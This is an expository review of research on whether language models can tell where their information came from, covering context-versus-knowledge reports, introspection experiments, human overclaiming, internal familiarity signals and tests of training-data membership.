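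Ranjan and colleagues explain the advantage for supplied words with Johnson and Raye's theory. In that theory, memories of perceived things contain more detail about their circumstances than memories of imagined things. This explanation is hard to reconcile with a d′ near zero, because a difference in detail should help a model tell supplied words from its own. People in similar tests also tend to call their own words external, but the bias may have different causes in people and models.

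Anyone with a transcript could have answered every question by checking whether the user's message contained a word or a blank. If the models had the whole conversation available, most failed to use information they had, like the students who were too distracted to remember where they had read a name. But the researchers left the context limit at the software's default. If the longer conversations exceeded that limit, the earliest pairs would have dropped out, and missing text would explain some of the errors.

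Feedback removed the preference for "external" but did not raise average accuracy, and models differed widely. With 10 pairs, Llama 3.3's d′ rose to 2.28, while the smallest Gemma model's fell to −0.95. A negative d′ means that a model can distinguish the two kinds of word to some extent but tends to give each the wrong label. Feedback also gives models a clue unrelated to memory. The shorter test had five words of each kind, so a model that always gave the opposite of the last correct answer would be right about 56% of the time.

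The models' confidence was almost unrelated to whether they were right. They rated it from 1 to 6, and in the delayed test the average ratings for right and wrong answers differed by 0.001 points. Without feedback, confidence was 0.06 points higher for right answers, and with feedback it was 0.06 points lower. Even Llama 3.3's confidence was a poor guide to its accuracy. After feedback on 10 pairs, a randomly chosen right answer had only a 34% chance of being rated higher than a randomly chosen wrong one, counting ties as half. This was because the model's confidence differed between the two kinds of word. Among supplied words alone, feedback made its confidence more informative.

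### The document or the model's own knowledge

A user who gives a model a document and asks a question about it may want to know whether the answer came from the document. Afendulev, Dontsov and colleagues (2026), in *Context or Knowledge*, studied what a model's reply to that question depends on. They used four open models with 7 to 32 billion weights and documents of one sentence. The instructions told the models to rely on a relevant document even if it contradicted what they knew, and otherwise to answer from knowledge. After answering, each model had to name its source as "context" or "knowledge". For the capital of France, the expected pattern was:

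| The document | Answer | Reported source |
|---|---|---|
| Says that the capital of France is Paris | Paris | Context |
| Says that the capital of France is Tokyo | Tokyo | Context |
| Says that the capital of Canada is Ottawa | Paris | Knowledge |
| Describes melting snow | Paris | Knowledge |

A model could produce these reports by rereading the document and checking whether it contains the answer. To test this, the researchers let a model read that the capital was Tokyo and answer "Tokyo". They then removed the document from the cache, or replaced it with an irrelevant one, before asking about the source. No report changed in any of the four models, although the models could quote the replacement document. Likewise, when a model had answered "Paris" from its own knowledge, giving it a document that said "Paris" did not make it report "context".

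Another possibility is that the model checks its answer against what it knows. The researchers tested this by pairing runs in which a model gave the same answer to the same question but reported different sources. They copied the cached keys and values for the question and answer from one run into the other. The recipient's document and all the visible words stayed the same, so checking the answer "Paris" against the model's knowledge should have given the same result. Instead, every report changed to match the run the cache came from. Copying from a run with the same kind of document changed none. When the documents were Wikipedia paragraphs instead of single sentences, 97 to 100% of the reports followed the copied cache.

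The researchers also found a way to change reports without copying a whole cache. In the two smaller models only, they calculated the average difference between the cached values after a supporting document and after an irrelevant one, then added it to the cache or subtracted it. Using three times the average difference reversed 98.9 to 100% of the reports for every kind of document, while random changes of the same size reversed at most 1.1%. At the normal size, the effect was much weaker and sometimes absent. But exchanging just this component between paired runs, in both keys and values, reversed 98% of reports in one model and all of them in the other, without enlarging it.

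These experiments are good evidence that a report can depend on a trace of earlier processing, but it is less clear what the trace represents. In three of the four models, copying only the question's cache changed 75 to 100% of the reports, while copying only the answer's cache changed at most 3%. Because the model processes the question before it writes any of the answer, much of the trace cannot be a record of how the answer was produced. It could represent the availability of a relevant document or the choice to rely on it.

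One result supports a connection with that choice. When Afendulev and colleagues made the same change to the values while the model was still reading the question and answering, the model often switched sources, against its instructions. Changes that favoured the model's own knowledge switched 71% of answers in one model and 51% in the other, and changes that favoured the document switched 85% and 73%. But a signal that a relevant document is present could also affect which source a model uses, so the result does not settle the question.

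The experiments also do not establish that such reports are reliable, as Afendulev and colleagues emphasise. They kept only runs in which the model gave the expected answer and report before any editing, so the 100% figures measure the effect of the edits, not the accuracy of the reports. They also used only one wording of the source question. When a document states something the model already learned in training, such as that Paris is the capital of France, the expected report is "context", but the model might have given the same answer from stored knowledge. A man who saw a football score on television and then heard it from his wife would have the same difficulty saying which source his answer came from.

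### Words placed in a model's mouth

Some chat software lets a user write part of the model's reply. The labels in the conversation then wrongly attribute the user's words to the model. The cache does not directly show who wrote them either, because a given model computes a word's keys and values only from that word and the text before it. They are the same whether the model chose the word or someone inserted it. The model can only judge whether it would have been likely to say that word.

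*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) investigated how Claude models judge whether they meant to say something. A model read a sentence and had to say what word came to mind. Lindsey replaced its answer with a random word, such as "bread", and asked whether it had meant to say that. The models typically said it was an accident.

Lindsey then repeated the test, but added a pattern representing bread to the model's activations while it processed the sentence, before it reached the inserted word. Claude Opus 4.1 disowned "bread" less often, and when it accepted the word, it confabulated a reason for having thought of it. Adding a pattern for an unrelated word had a smaller effect, and adding the bread pattern after the inserted word did not have the same effect. Of the nine Claude models, Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 showed the effect most strongly.

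Lindsey thinks the model compares the word with its own earlier prediction of what it would say, which he calls a prior intention. A simpler explanation is that the added pattern made the sentence seem related to bread, and the model then worked out afresh that "bread" was a natural response. Lindsey checked that the model could still copy the sentence accurately, but a model could do that even if the sentence seemed related to bread. He accepts that the mechanism could lie anywhere between these two. In either case, the model's answer depends on its state before the word appeared.

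The result resembles the unconscious plagiarism of the students who had improved other people's ideas. Signs of the concept of bread in the model's internal state made it more likely to claim a word that someone else had inserted. Lindsey also stresses that such abilities are highly unreliable and that his method puts models in a situation they would never normally encounter.

### What carries over to training data

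A model's report about a source can therefore use a real trace if earlier processing left one, so it is wrong to dismiss every such report as a guess based on what sounds plausible. But the delayed word test is a reason for caution even when the information is in the conversation, and training data is a harder case.

The distinction between "context" and "knowledge" is also much coarser than those people usually want to make about training data. "Knowledge" covers everything the model learned in training, so a correct report of "knowledge" rules out the document in the context as the source but doesn't identify any text the model learned from.

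When a model answers from its own knowledge, the cache can contain information about a training source only if the weights supply it. Training with document identifiers might provide such information, as might recency traces. Otherwise, the model would have to infer which book or website a fact came from.

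## How a false report of having read a text can arise

The patient who told Schacter and colleagues that she had learned of Henry Fonda's invented allergy from a newspaper was confabulating, which is psychologists' term for giving a false account of the past or of one's own reasons without intending to deceive. Healthy people make a related mistake when they claim to know of books, people or places that do not exist. Both errors suggest ways a language model could come to say that it has read a text it was never trained on.

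### When people fail to check what memory returns

Healthy people often reject a false memory because it conflicts with something else they know. They might reject a memory of seeing Frank at a party, for example, because they know he was out of town that night. A patient who confabulates might accept the memory. Šardi and Repovš (2025), in *Development and Validation of a Paradigm for Eliciting Confabulation*, link confabulation to poor monitoring and verification during retrieval, citing a review by Asaf Gilboa and Morris Moscovitch.

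Theories of this kind came mainly from studies of how patients remember their own lives. *Memory monitoring failure in confabulation* (2010) reports a test of whether the same failure affects general knowledge. To recall a fact, a person has to specify what to look for and then check what comes to mind, and either step can go wrong. To focus on checking, the researchers asked people to accept or reject complete statements. Some contained a well-known trap, such as the claim that Moses took two animals of each kind onto the Ark. Even healthy people often accept this, although they know it was Noah.

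The researchers varied how closely the false detail resembled the true one, and everyone was more likely to accept it when the resemblance was closer. Two groups of patients, one that confabulated and one that did not, accepted details that resembled the truth more often than healthy people did. Only the confabulating patients were also unusually likely to accept details unrelated to the truth.

The researchers interpret this with a model in which checking involves two processes. For example, a rough check may be enough to reject Napoleon as captain of the Ark, while rejecting Moses requires a closer comparison with what one knows. Both groups of patients had trouble with the closer comparison, and the confabulating patients apparently had trouble with the rough check too. A poor search of memory probably doesn't explain this, because the statements supplied everything the patients had to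 judge. The experiment is less informative about why some patients invent whole episodes, because nobody had to produce an answer.

### Claiming to know things that do not exist

In 1972 two researchers asked people in a consumer survey how familiar they were with various items, none of which existed. Any claim to know one was false, which made false claims easy to count. But someone who knows a great deal may also say yes more readily, and we can't separate knowledge from readiness to say yes by counting only false claims.

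In *The Over-Claiming Technique* (2003), Paulhus, Harms and colleagues solved this by mixing real and invented items, as in a recognition test. Their questionnaire has 150 items in ten categories, such as books and poems, authors and characters, physical sciences, and consumer products. Each category has twelve real items and three plausible inventions. People rate each item from 0 ("never heard of it") to 6 ("know it very well").

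In a group of 137 students, the average student claimed at least some familiarity with 44% of the real items (about 53) and 25% of the invented ones (seven or eight). Treating these averages as one person's hit and false alarm rates gives a d′ of about 0.5, so the students could tell real items from invented ones, but not very well. About 88% of their claims were about real items, but this figure is high partly because 80% of the items were real. With equal numbers of real and invented items, it would have been 64%.

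Paulhus and colleagues scored each student on accuracy, measured by d′, and on the criterion. Students with higher IQ scores were more accurate. Students with narcissistic traits had looser criteria, and so did those who rated their intelligence more highly than their IQ scores warranted. In an earlier sample of 44 students, people who overclaimed in one category tended to overclaim in the others, and their criterion scores correlated at 0.80 with those from eight weeks earlier. So a person's criterion seems to be partly a lasting habit.

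Instructions also affected how much people overclaimed. In an experiment with 239 students, half read on the cover page that some items did not exist, and the other half read that some items were very difficult. The students who noticed the warning overclaimed less. In another experiment, 76 students answered one short version of the questionnaire honestly, then answered a second version to make the best possible impression. They overclaimed more the second time, although their answers were anonymous and they knew that some items were invented. Their knowledge can hardly have changed between the two versions. Everyone answered honestly first, so practice may have contributed, but Paulhus and colleagues cite earlier work in which repetition alone had only a small effect.

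### Inferring knowledge from expertise

People who overclaim may believe what they claim, because they infer it from what they think they know about the subject. Some overclaiming is probably dishonest, as the students who were trying to impress suggest. *Impossible Knowledge*, from the Association for Psychological Science, describes a habitual overclaimer whom its writer grew up with and simply called a liar.

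According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Self-Proclaimed Experts More Vulnerable to the Illusion of Knowledge*, Stav Atir, Emily Rosenzweig and David Dunning asked 100 people to rate their general knowledge of personal finance and their knowledge of 15 financial terms for *When Knowledge Knows No Bounds*. Three of the terms, including "pre-rated stocks" and "annualized credit", were invented. People who thought they knew a lot about finance were more likely to claim knowledge of the invented terms, whatever their actual knowledge. Even after a warning that some terms were made up, self-proclaimed experts in biology were more likely than others to claim to recognise the invented term "meta-toxins".

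People who overclaim might also be boastful about their expertise, so Atir and colleagues changed how expert people felt. Some people took an easy quiz on famous US cities, some a difficult one on obscure places, and some no quiz. Those who took the easy quiz rated their knowledge of geography more highly and were more likely to say they knew of places that do not exist, such as Cashmere, Oregon. Because people were randomly assigned, this is stronger evidence that they infer what they know from how expert they feel than the finance study, which relied on people's existing opinions of themselves.

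The other items in a list can have a similar effect. OBHDP (2025), the newsletter of a journal on organisational behaviour, summarises seven later studies by the same three researchers. People were more likely to claim knowledge of invented finance terms when the list also contained familiar terms, such as "bond" and "debt", than when it contained obscure ones like "hurdle rate". The researchers' explanation is that people who recognised the familiar terms concluded that they knew about finance and so probably knew the invented terms too. In a paper summarised by OBHDP (2024), they also propose that people who actually know more about a topic overclaim less.

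Overclaiming has at least two possible causes. An invented term may feel familiar, perhaps because its parts are familiar, or a person may reason that somebody with their knowledge would know it. The two are hard to separate in a questionnaire and will be just as hard to separate in a language model.

### A familiar name and an invented answer

Questions about names provide some of the best evidence that recognition can control a model's answers. When researchers asked Claude 3.5 Haiku which sport Michael Batkin plays, it apologised and said it could find no record of him. When they removed the chat format and had it complete a sentence about his sport, it wrote "pickleball". The chat version had learned to avoid such guesses, and the researchers wanted to know how.

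The researchers identified patterns of internal activity that influenced the reply, then strengthened or weakened them to test their effect. One group of patterns made the model say that it could not answer. This group was active by default in any chat, and an unfamiliar name strengthened it. When the question was about the basketball player Michael Jordan, patterns associated with known names and known answers suppressed this group, and the model replied "Basketball". When the researchers strengthened the known-name and known-answer patterns during the question about Batkin, the model named a seemingly random sport, such as chess.

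The same mechanism can fail without any interference. When asked to name a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known deep learning researcher, the model gave the title of a famous deep learning paper that he did not write. Some of the known-name and known-answer patterns were active, though more weakly than for Jordan, and when the researchers suppressed them enough, the model declined to answer. When asked about a less famous researcher, it declined without any interference. The model apparently recognised Karpathy's name, which was enough to make it answer even though it could not recall a paper of his, so it named a paper that fitted his field.

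As in the false-fame experiments, the familiarity was real but misleading, since familiarity with a name is a poor guide to whether one can list the person's papers. The error also closely resembles confabulation, because a check on the answer failed. Claude 3.5 Haiku had a rough check, but it depended on whether the name was familiar, not on whether the answer was correct. The default refusal suggests that Šardi and Repovš go too far when they write that current language models lack the mechanisms with which people validate what they recall.

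*Do I Know This Entity?* reports similar mechanisms for athletes, films and other subjects. The researchers could make a model refuse questions about things it knew, or invent details about things it did not, by changing its internal activity along certain directions. They had found these directions in a model without chat training, but changing them also affected refusals in the chat version. Chat training therefore seems to have used a form of recognition that already existed.

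The evidence from these experiments is limited. The changes that produced interesting effects in Claude 3.5 Haiku were often much larger than the patterns' normal strength, and strengthening the "unfamiliar name" patterns was not enough to make the model refuse the question about Jordan. The researchers also could not tell whether the mechanism reflects any deeper awareness of what the model knows or is only a plausible guess based on the name. Recognising a name is also different from recognising a text, since Karpathy's name could have appeared in thousands of training documents, none of which he wrote.

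### From a signal to a "yes"

Suppose a user makes up a Victorian novel called *The Widow of Harrow Lane* and asks a model whether it has read it. The title is new, but it resembles many real ones, so it may produce a moderately strong familiarity signal. If the user pastes in a page instead, the signal could come from how easily the model predicts the words. A good imitation of Victorian prose might be easier to predict than a clumsily written page from a real Victorian novel.

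Even if this signal influences the answer, the answer also depends on the model's criterion for answering yes. Training probably sets much of that criterion. A model trained to admit ignorance will need a stronger signal to answer yes than one trained to be agreeable. The wording of the prompt should matter too. "You must have read *The Widow of Harrow Lane*" encourages a yes, while a warning that some of the titles are invented should make the model more cautious, as it did the students.

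Once the model has written "Yes", it predicts the rest of its answer from text that includes that word. People who say they have read a novel usually go on to say something about it and seldom add that they remember nothing, so the model is likely to continue with a remark about the plot, the author or the date. If the weights contain nothing about this book, the model can still use what is typical of Victorian novels, and might say that the book first appeared in monthly instalments in the 1860s and that the widow has a secret. People fill gaps in memory in the same way when they guess that a toothbrush was in the bathroom because toothbrushes usually are.

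A model can invent details about reading a text whether or not it is right that it has read it. In an experiment by Lindsey, researchers told Claude models that they might insert a "thought" into the models' internal activity, and sometimes did so. Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 noticed and correctly named the inserted concept about 20% of the time under the best conditions. In one case, the model recognised a pattern representing text in capital letters and connected it with shouting, but it also described the thought as overly intense. Lindsey could verify that the model had detected and identified the pattern, but the description may have been an embellishment that the question encouraged. Similarly, a model could be right that it was trained on a novel and still make up everything it says about reading it.

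A person can stop this process by checking the answer before giving it, and a model that reasons in writing may be able to do the same. Its reasoning might show that it cannot name a single character, or that the novel came out after its training ended. But a check works only if it uses information that distinguishes true claims from false ones. Producing a plausible plot would not help, since the model can do that even for *The Widow of Harrow Lane*.

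### How much the criterion matters

Signal detection theory can show how such a model behaves when its signal is weak. Suppose that half of the texts a user asks about are members and that d′ is 0.3. Hayes and colleagues' results imply a range that includes this value after one pass of pretraining, but a model without comparison models would probably have a lower d′. At criterion c, the model answers yes for a fraction Φ(0.3 − c) of the members and Φ(−c) of the non-members.

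| Criterion | Yes to members | Yes to non-members | Yes to all texts | Share of yeses that are true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lax (c = −1) | 90% | 84% | 87% | 52% |
| Medium (c = 0) | 62% | 50% | 56% | 55% |
| Strict (c = 1) | 24% | 16% | 20% | 60% |

The strict model claims to have read fewer than a quarter as many texts as the lax one, but its claims are only slightly more often true. They are right 60% of the time, compared with 50% for a model that says yes at random. A user might reasonably mistake the strict model's caution for good knowledge of what it has read.

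The criterion has so little effect on the share of claims that are true because the signal is weak. With a d′ of 2, moving from the lax criterion to the strict one would raise that share from 54% to 84%. If developers train a model with weak familiarity to be more modest, it will mostly make fewer claims. To make its claims much more reliable, they would need to give it a better signal or some other evidence.

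The choice of texts matters far more. If p is the share of members among the texts in question, H the rate of yeses to members and F the rate of yeses to non-members, then

share of yeses that are true = pH / (pH + (1 − p)F)

At the medium criterion, 92% of the model's yes answers are correct if nine in ten of the texts were in its training data, but only 12% are correct if one in ten were. A teacher who asks about famous novels and an author who asks about unpublished manuscripts could therefore reach opposite conclusions about the same model without learning much about its memory.

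A few examples will not reveal a signal this weak either. At the medium criterion, it would take tests on about 140 members and 140 non-members for the difference between 62% and 50% to reach two standard errors. At the lax criterion, where the rates are 90% and 84%, it would take about 230 of each.

### Predictions of the familiarity account

If a model's answer comes from a weak familiarity signal, its false claims should be most common for non-members that produce a strong signal for some other reason, such as being easy to predict, paraphrasing something in the training data, or having a title that sounds famous. Suppose the signal for fluent non-members averages half a standard deviation above that for non-members in general, and the signal for awkward members averages half a standard deviation below that for other members. With a d′ of 0.3, the medium criterion and the same spread within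 each group, the model would claim to have read 69% of the fluent non-members but only 42% of the awkward members.

A model should do better at choosing which of two texts it was trained on than at answering yes or no about one. At the lax criterion in the table, its yes-or-no answers are right only 53% of the time, and the best criterion would raise this to 56%. If it instead picked the more familiar of two random texts, one from its training data and one from outside it, it would be right 58% of the time. The gain would be larger with well-matched pairs, as it was for Norman and O'Reilly's networks. If the signals for the two texts had a correlation of 0.9 and still differed by 0.3 on average, the model would choose correctly 75% of the time.

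The model should do badly when a user asks whether it has read a slightly altered copy of a member. If original texts lie 0.3 standard deviations above ordinary non-members and altered copies 0.27 above, a model using the medium criterion would say it had read 62% of the originals and 61% of the copies. A person could reject a copy by remembering the original sentence, and a model that can recite the text might do the same, so the prediction applies only to texts the model cannot recite. It is also limited to yes-or-no questions, since a model might still prefer the original when it sees both versions.

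A model's details about where it read a text are likely to be right mainly when the origin is typical. A model asked where it read an old novel might name Project Gutenberg, a free online library of books whose copyright has expired, and this will often be correct. If the only copy in the training data came from a schoolteacher's website, the model would probably still name Project Gutenberg. As with the physics papers, only correct answers about unusual origins would be evidence of source memory.

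Finally, a model may reproduce a text without acknowledging that it has read it. A model can continue a memorised passage without judging whether it has seen the words before, just as people asked for new ideas can offer old ones. If the user then asks whether it has read the passage, the model may say no because it applies a strict criterion or has a habit of denial. The strict model in the table denies having read 76% of its training texts. The figure may not be much lower for texts it can recite, since the texts that Hayes and colleagues could extract most easily were not the easiest to identify as training data. A model could therefore recite a text and then deny having read it without trying to hide anything.

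### When fame is enough

A model could answer these questions quite well without any memory signal for the text, by inferring that famous works were probably in its training data. People who took the easy geography quiz made a similar inference when they concluded from their apparent expertise that they knew a place.

A model can appear to remember its training data well when its answers depend only on how famous a work is. Suppose half of the works a user asks about are famous and half are obscure, and that 90% of the famous works and 20% of the obscure ones were in the training data. A model that answers yes for every famous work and no for every obscure one will accept 82% of the works that were in the training data and 11% of those that were not. This corresponds to a d′ of about 2.1, far higher than researchers usually find after pretraining. But within each group the model gives the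 same answer for every work, so its answers don't distinguish the works it was trained on from the others in that group.

This explanation predicts that the model will claim to have read a famous book that the developers removed from its training data, and will deny having read an obscure blog post that they included. Removing the title, the author and any recognisable names from the prompt should make its answers much worse, unless it can still identify the source. If two texts are equally famous but only one was in the training data, the model should be unable to tell which.

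Inference from fame also predicts that details will be right only when they are typical, so that result would not distinguish it from familiarity. False claims about famous-sounding titles would not distinguish the two either. The known-name mechanism lies somewhere between these explanations. The model recognises "Herman Melville" because the name appeared often in its training data, which is a kind of familiarity, but with the name. If that familiarity leads the model to report having read one of Melville's minor poems, the claim depends on his fame, although the model need not have reasoned about it.

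### A learned answer

The model may also have learned from example dialogues how to answer when someone asks whether it has read a text. In some, the AI may say "Yes, I'm familiar with that book", and in others the AI may say that it does not read books as people do. A model could repeat either answer without using any information about the text.

A model's stock claim to have read a classic novel can be true without being grounded. Lindsey calls a self-description grounded if a different internal state would have led to a different description. He points out that a model might correctly describe itself as a transformer only because it was trained to, without inspecting its own workings.

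A stock answer should be the same whether or not a text was in the training data, and whether the text is fluent or awkward. It should change when the question is reworded to resemble different example dialogues, or when post-training differs. Two models with the same pretraining could then give opposite answers about every book. Different post-training might also make a model that relied on familiarity say yes more or less often, but that model should still say yes more often for texts in its training data than for other texts.

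A stock "no" can be hard to distinguish from a very strict criterion by looking at the answers alone. The model's probabilities may help. Before it writes "No", it assigns some probability to "Yes", which might average 4% for texts in its training data and 3% for other texts. Over enough texts, such a difference would reveal a signal that is missing from the answers. A forced choice could also reveal it. Lindsey found that some older Claude models were reluctant to take part in introspective exercises, and that versions trained to avoid refusals did better. A model that refuses to say what it has read may similarly have some ability to tell.

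### Tests that would separate the explanations

The three explanations are easiest to tell apart when members and non-members are equally famous and equally easy to predict, as they are on average after random assignment.

| Test | Familiarity signal | Inference from fame | Stock answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matched members and non-members | Slightly more yeses to members | No difference | No difference |
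| Famous work left out of training | Yes if the title or style seems familiar | Yes | Same answer as for any other work |
| Anonymous passages from obscure texts | Slightly more yeses to members | No difference | No difference |
| Choice between a matched member and non-member | Better than chance | Chance | Chance |
| Different post-training | Yes rate changes, but members keep their advantage | Still follows fame | Answers to all texts may change |
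| Researchers strengthen the familiarity signal for one text | More likely to say yes | No change | No change |

The last test would be the most direct because it would establish whether the answer depends on the signal. It would also be the hardest, since researchers would first have to find a pattern of activity that represents familiarity with the text itself rather than with its title, author or subject.

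A real model may well combine all three. Post-training could supply a default answer, a famous title could override it, and a weak familiarity signal could decide the answer when the title is missing. The explanation could also differ between questions. A model might answer "Have you read *Moby-Dick*?" from the novel's fame, but have to rely on something else when a user pastes in an unattributed paragraph and asks whether it seems familiar.

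## What tests of language models' reports show

Most of the evidence on these predictions comes from studies of related questions. Researchers have tested whether models claim to know things that do not exist, and whether they can distinguish a real passage from paraphrases of it. They have rarely asked a model whether it has read a text and then checked the answer against its training data.

### Claims about things that do not exist

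If false claims come from familiarity, models should make them about things that resemble things in their training data. Jung and Gonen (2026), in *PHANTOMBENCH*, tested 23 models on invented concepts that resemble real ones. They made the concepts by recombining parts of real names, which gave examples such as "levamisole dermatitis" and the "Delta Air train crash". They kept only the 62,411 concepts that never occurred in Dolma, a public collection of 3.4 billion documents.

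Six open models with 7 to 12 billion weights answered questions about all of them. Asked whether a concept existed, they treated it as real 16.2% of the time. Asked what it meant, they did so 33.4% of the time. The table shows how often some of the models went along with an invented term, on a smaller set of about 1,000:

| | Does it exist? | What does it mean? | When did it originate? |
|---|---|---|---|
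| Qwen 3, 8 billion weights | 4.9% | 9.1% | 3.9% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion weights | 14.3% | 26.4% | 0.9% |
| Gemma 3, 12 billion weights | 33.3% | 87.3% | 69.3% |
| GPT-OSS, 20 billion weights, low reasoning | 4.1% | 54.8% | 55.0% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 6.3% | 41.6% | 14.1% |

All five models made more false claims when asked what a term meant. Such a question presupposes that the term exists, much as "You must have read *The Widow of Harrow Lane*" presupposes that the book exists. Questions about dates also presuppose existence, but Llama 3.1 almost never answered them. Jung and Gonen suggest that it is harder to give a plausible answer to a question about dates. A model can build a definition of "levamisole dermatitis" from the words in the term, but those words don't indicate a date.

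Most of the models declined to answer far more often about invented concepts than about common real ones, so a stock answer cannot explain these results. But the three models that declined most often on invented concepts also tended to decline more often on real ones, so some of their apparent good judgment is general caution, meaning a stricter criterion for answering.

The comparison with rare concepts is more informative about weak familiarity. Jung and Gonen chose rare real concepts that occurred at most 15 times in Dolma and common ones that occurred at least 500 times. They compared eight models across four kinds of question and two sets of concepts. How often models declined to answer questions about invented concepts correlated at 0.78 with how often they declined for rare concepts, but only at 0.31 with how often they declined for common ones. Models also declined in similar ways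 for invented and rare concepts. Matching the mix of responses for invented concepts to the mix for rare ones would typically require reclassifying 9% of the responses, compared with 43% for common ones.

This result would be expected if a few mentions left a signal too weak to change the answer, but it does not prove that they do. The correlation could be high even if models declined somewhat less often on rare concepts than on invented ones. The common concepts are also both frequent in the data and well known, so the experiment cannot separate familiarity from inference based on fame.

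Some models with extra training in a field resemble the self-proclaimed experts in the overclaiming studies. A legal model accepted invented legal terms 90% of the time, against 64% for its general-purpose base. One medical model also had a higher rate than its base, 76% against 67%, but another had a much lower rate, 47% against 90%. Extra training changes how a model answers as well as what it knows, so these comparisons do not show that the models inferred anything from their expertise.

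Jung and Gonen also read 64 responses in which a model had declined, and 11 of them still contained false information about something related. One model correctly said that it knew of no "Delta Air train crash", but then described a different accident that it seems to have made up.

### An internal signal that most models do not use

A model can have a familiarity signal and still answer as if it had none. Brzezinka (2026), in *Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models*, measured both the signal and the answers in twelve models, using 240 invented names and the names of 1,200 real Polish athletes, writers, musicians and cities, from the obscure to the famous. Each model got a one-sentence question about a name, and a probe read the model's activations at the last token of the question.

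In the largest model of each of the four families, the probe gave a random real name a higher score than a random invented one 86 to 93% of the time. Part of this could come from spelling, since a classifier given only the letters of the name scored the real one higher 79% of the time. In the models with extra training on Polish text, the score also rose with views of the person's or city's Polish Wikipedia page. Brzezinka tested two of these models both before and after the Polish training, and the correlation with page views rose from 0.10 to 0.28 in one and from 0.19 to 0.36 in the other. This supports the idea of a graded signal that grows with exposure, although page views are only a stand-in for how often a name occurred in training.

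The largest models of three families never declined in 1,600 answers each, although their activations distinguished real names from invented ones. Only Gemma-4-12B declined at all, in 44% of its answers about real names and 62% of those about invented ones. If we count not declining as judging the name real, its answers correspond to a d′ of about 0.4, while the probe's accuracy for the same model implies a d′ of about 1.6. The d′ for its answers is lowered by differences in how often it declined across subjects. It declined to describe more than half of the real people but only 3% of the real cities.

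Brzezinka then changed the signal in Gemma-4-12B. Adding a pattern that represented unfamiliarity raised refusals about well-known athletes from 24% to 100%. Adding the opposite pattern reduced refusals about obscure and invented athletes from 73% to zero, and the model fluently invented biographies for them. Random patterns of the same strength garbled the output without producing refusals. This kind of intervention should distinguish familiarity from a stock answer, and the results favour familiarity for this model.

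This result concerns names rather than texts, and it comes from one model. Brzezinka tested only 42 athletes of each kind and used the same athletes to find the pattern. The changes also continued while the model wrote its answer, so the experiment shows that such a signal can control refusal, but not that it normally does. Without any intervention, the model declined more often for obscure real athletes (81%) than for invented ones (64%). With such small samples, that difference could be due to chance, but it is the opposite of what one would expect if the model could distinguish people who appeared in its training data from those who didn't.

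Three of the four model families are best described as answering by default. They have a familiarity signal, but it has no visible effect on whether they answer, so a user who asked about an invented writer would learn nothing about the signal from getting a reply.

### Familiarity and firmness

Familiarity might also affect how readily a model changes its answer. In *Epistemic Familiarity is Associated With Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, Dies, Maynard and colleagues (2025) asked 21 models whether true statements, such as that the city of Surat is in India, were true, false or neither. They then asked again after showing the model 100 other statements. Some came from well-known fiction, such as that Bikini Bottom is in the Pacific Ocean, and others used made-up words, such as "The city of Norminsk is located in Jamoates."

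After the made-up statements, the typical model stopped accepting just over half of the true statements about cities that it had accepted before. After the fictional ones, it stopped accepting 17 to 27%, depending on the selection. For definitions of words, the figures were 49 to 67% after the made-up statements and 29 to 34% after the fictional ones. The pattern was weaker for statements about medicines.

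The experiment varied the familiarity of the surrounding statements, not of the statement being judged. The models may have answered "neither" only because a page of nonsense words made it seem the expected answer. An exploratory analysis addresses the familiarity of the statement itself more directly. In 15 of the 21 models, the true statements that the model stopped accepting tended to involve rare or obscure concepts.

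A follow-up, *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad, 2026), measures how fragile a model's beliefs are. For example, a model may strongly support "Oslo is in Norway" but hold that belief fragilely because it also treats "Oslo is in Sweden" as plausible. Among the other statements the model does not reject, the measure counts those that would leave its support for the belief high enough. In 30 of 36 combinations of model and subject, more fragile beliefs moved more than less fragile ones with equal support when a user objected three times. This difference was clearly distinct from zero in only 11 combinations, and one other combination showed a clear difference in the opposite direction.

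Neither experiment included questions about reading, and the second did not measure familiarity. They still suggest caution about the common practice of testing a chatbot by asking "Are you sure?" If a model then withdraws its claim to have read a novel, the withdrawal may reflect the surrounding conversation or the model's other beliefs as much as the strength of any memory.

### Interrogating a model

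*Have You Ever Seen Them?* (Zhu and Yang, 2026) tests whether a model's training data included information about a person, using a method that borrows from police interviews. The researchers gave a model the person's name, with up to 20 related names as clues, and asked "Who is" that person. They repeated the question with the clues in a different order, with some clues missing or false, or with more randomness in the model's replies. A classifier then used the similarity of the replies to judge whether the information had been in the training data. Despite the paper's title, this judgment does not depend on the model saying that it saw the information.

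The reasoning is that a model's answers will repeat the same facts if it has real knowledge, and will contain different made-up details each time if it doesn't. Zhu and Yang used models whose training data is public. For OpenLLaMA-7B, the best version of the method had an AUC of 0.97 for people, and another setting of the same version classified 93% correctly.

The lures may explain part of this success. To create a person the model could not have encountered, Zhu and Yang joined halves of two names and took each clue from a different Wikipedia article. For a real person, all the clues came from that person's own article. If the clues were a basketball league, two teams and a coach, a model that had never encountered the name would still answer "a basketball player" each time, but if they were a river, a bishop, a film and a chemical company, its answer would depend on which clue came first.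 The classifier could therefore be detecting whether the clues belong together. Real people who became known only after the model's training would make better lures, because their clues would fit together.

Even without this problem, the method would show what a model knows about a person, not what it can report about its training. Inferring training data from such knowledge resembles claiming to have read *Moby-Dick* because one knows about the whale.

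### Choosing the real passage

The familiarity account predicts that a model will do better when it can compare texts. If the model instead infers from a book's fame that the book was in its training data, comparison should not help when both texts come from the same book. *DE-COP* (Duarte, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) introduced a test in which the texts nearly do. A model sees a passage from a book beside three paraphrases of it and has to pick the original. It answers 24 times, once for each order of the four options, because models tend to favour certain positions.

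The test used 165 books. Some came out in 2023 or later, after the models' training, and the others were mostly older bestsellers. For the older books, ChatGPT and Claude 2.1 picked the original passage 72% and 73% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. Across five other models, a random older book scored higher than a random new one 92% of the time on average. Ten people took the test and were right 34% of the time, doing better on the new books than on the older ones.

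The 92% is for whole books, each represented by about 34 passages, and corresponds to a d′ of 2. If the passages varied independently and the books did not differ otherwise, a d′ of about 0.34 per passage would be enough to produce it. So strong detection of books is compatible with the weak signal for single texts assumed in the earlier predictions. The older books were also bestsellers that people quote widely online, so the models may have been trained on some of the passages many times.

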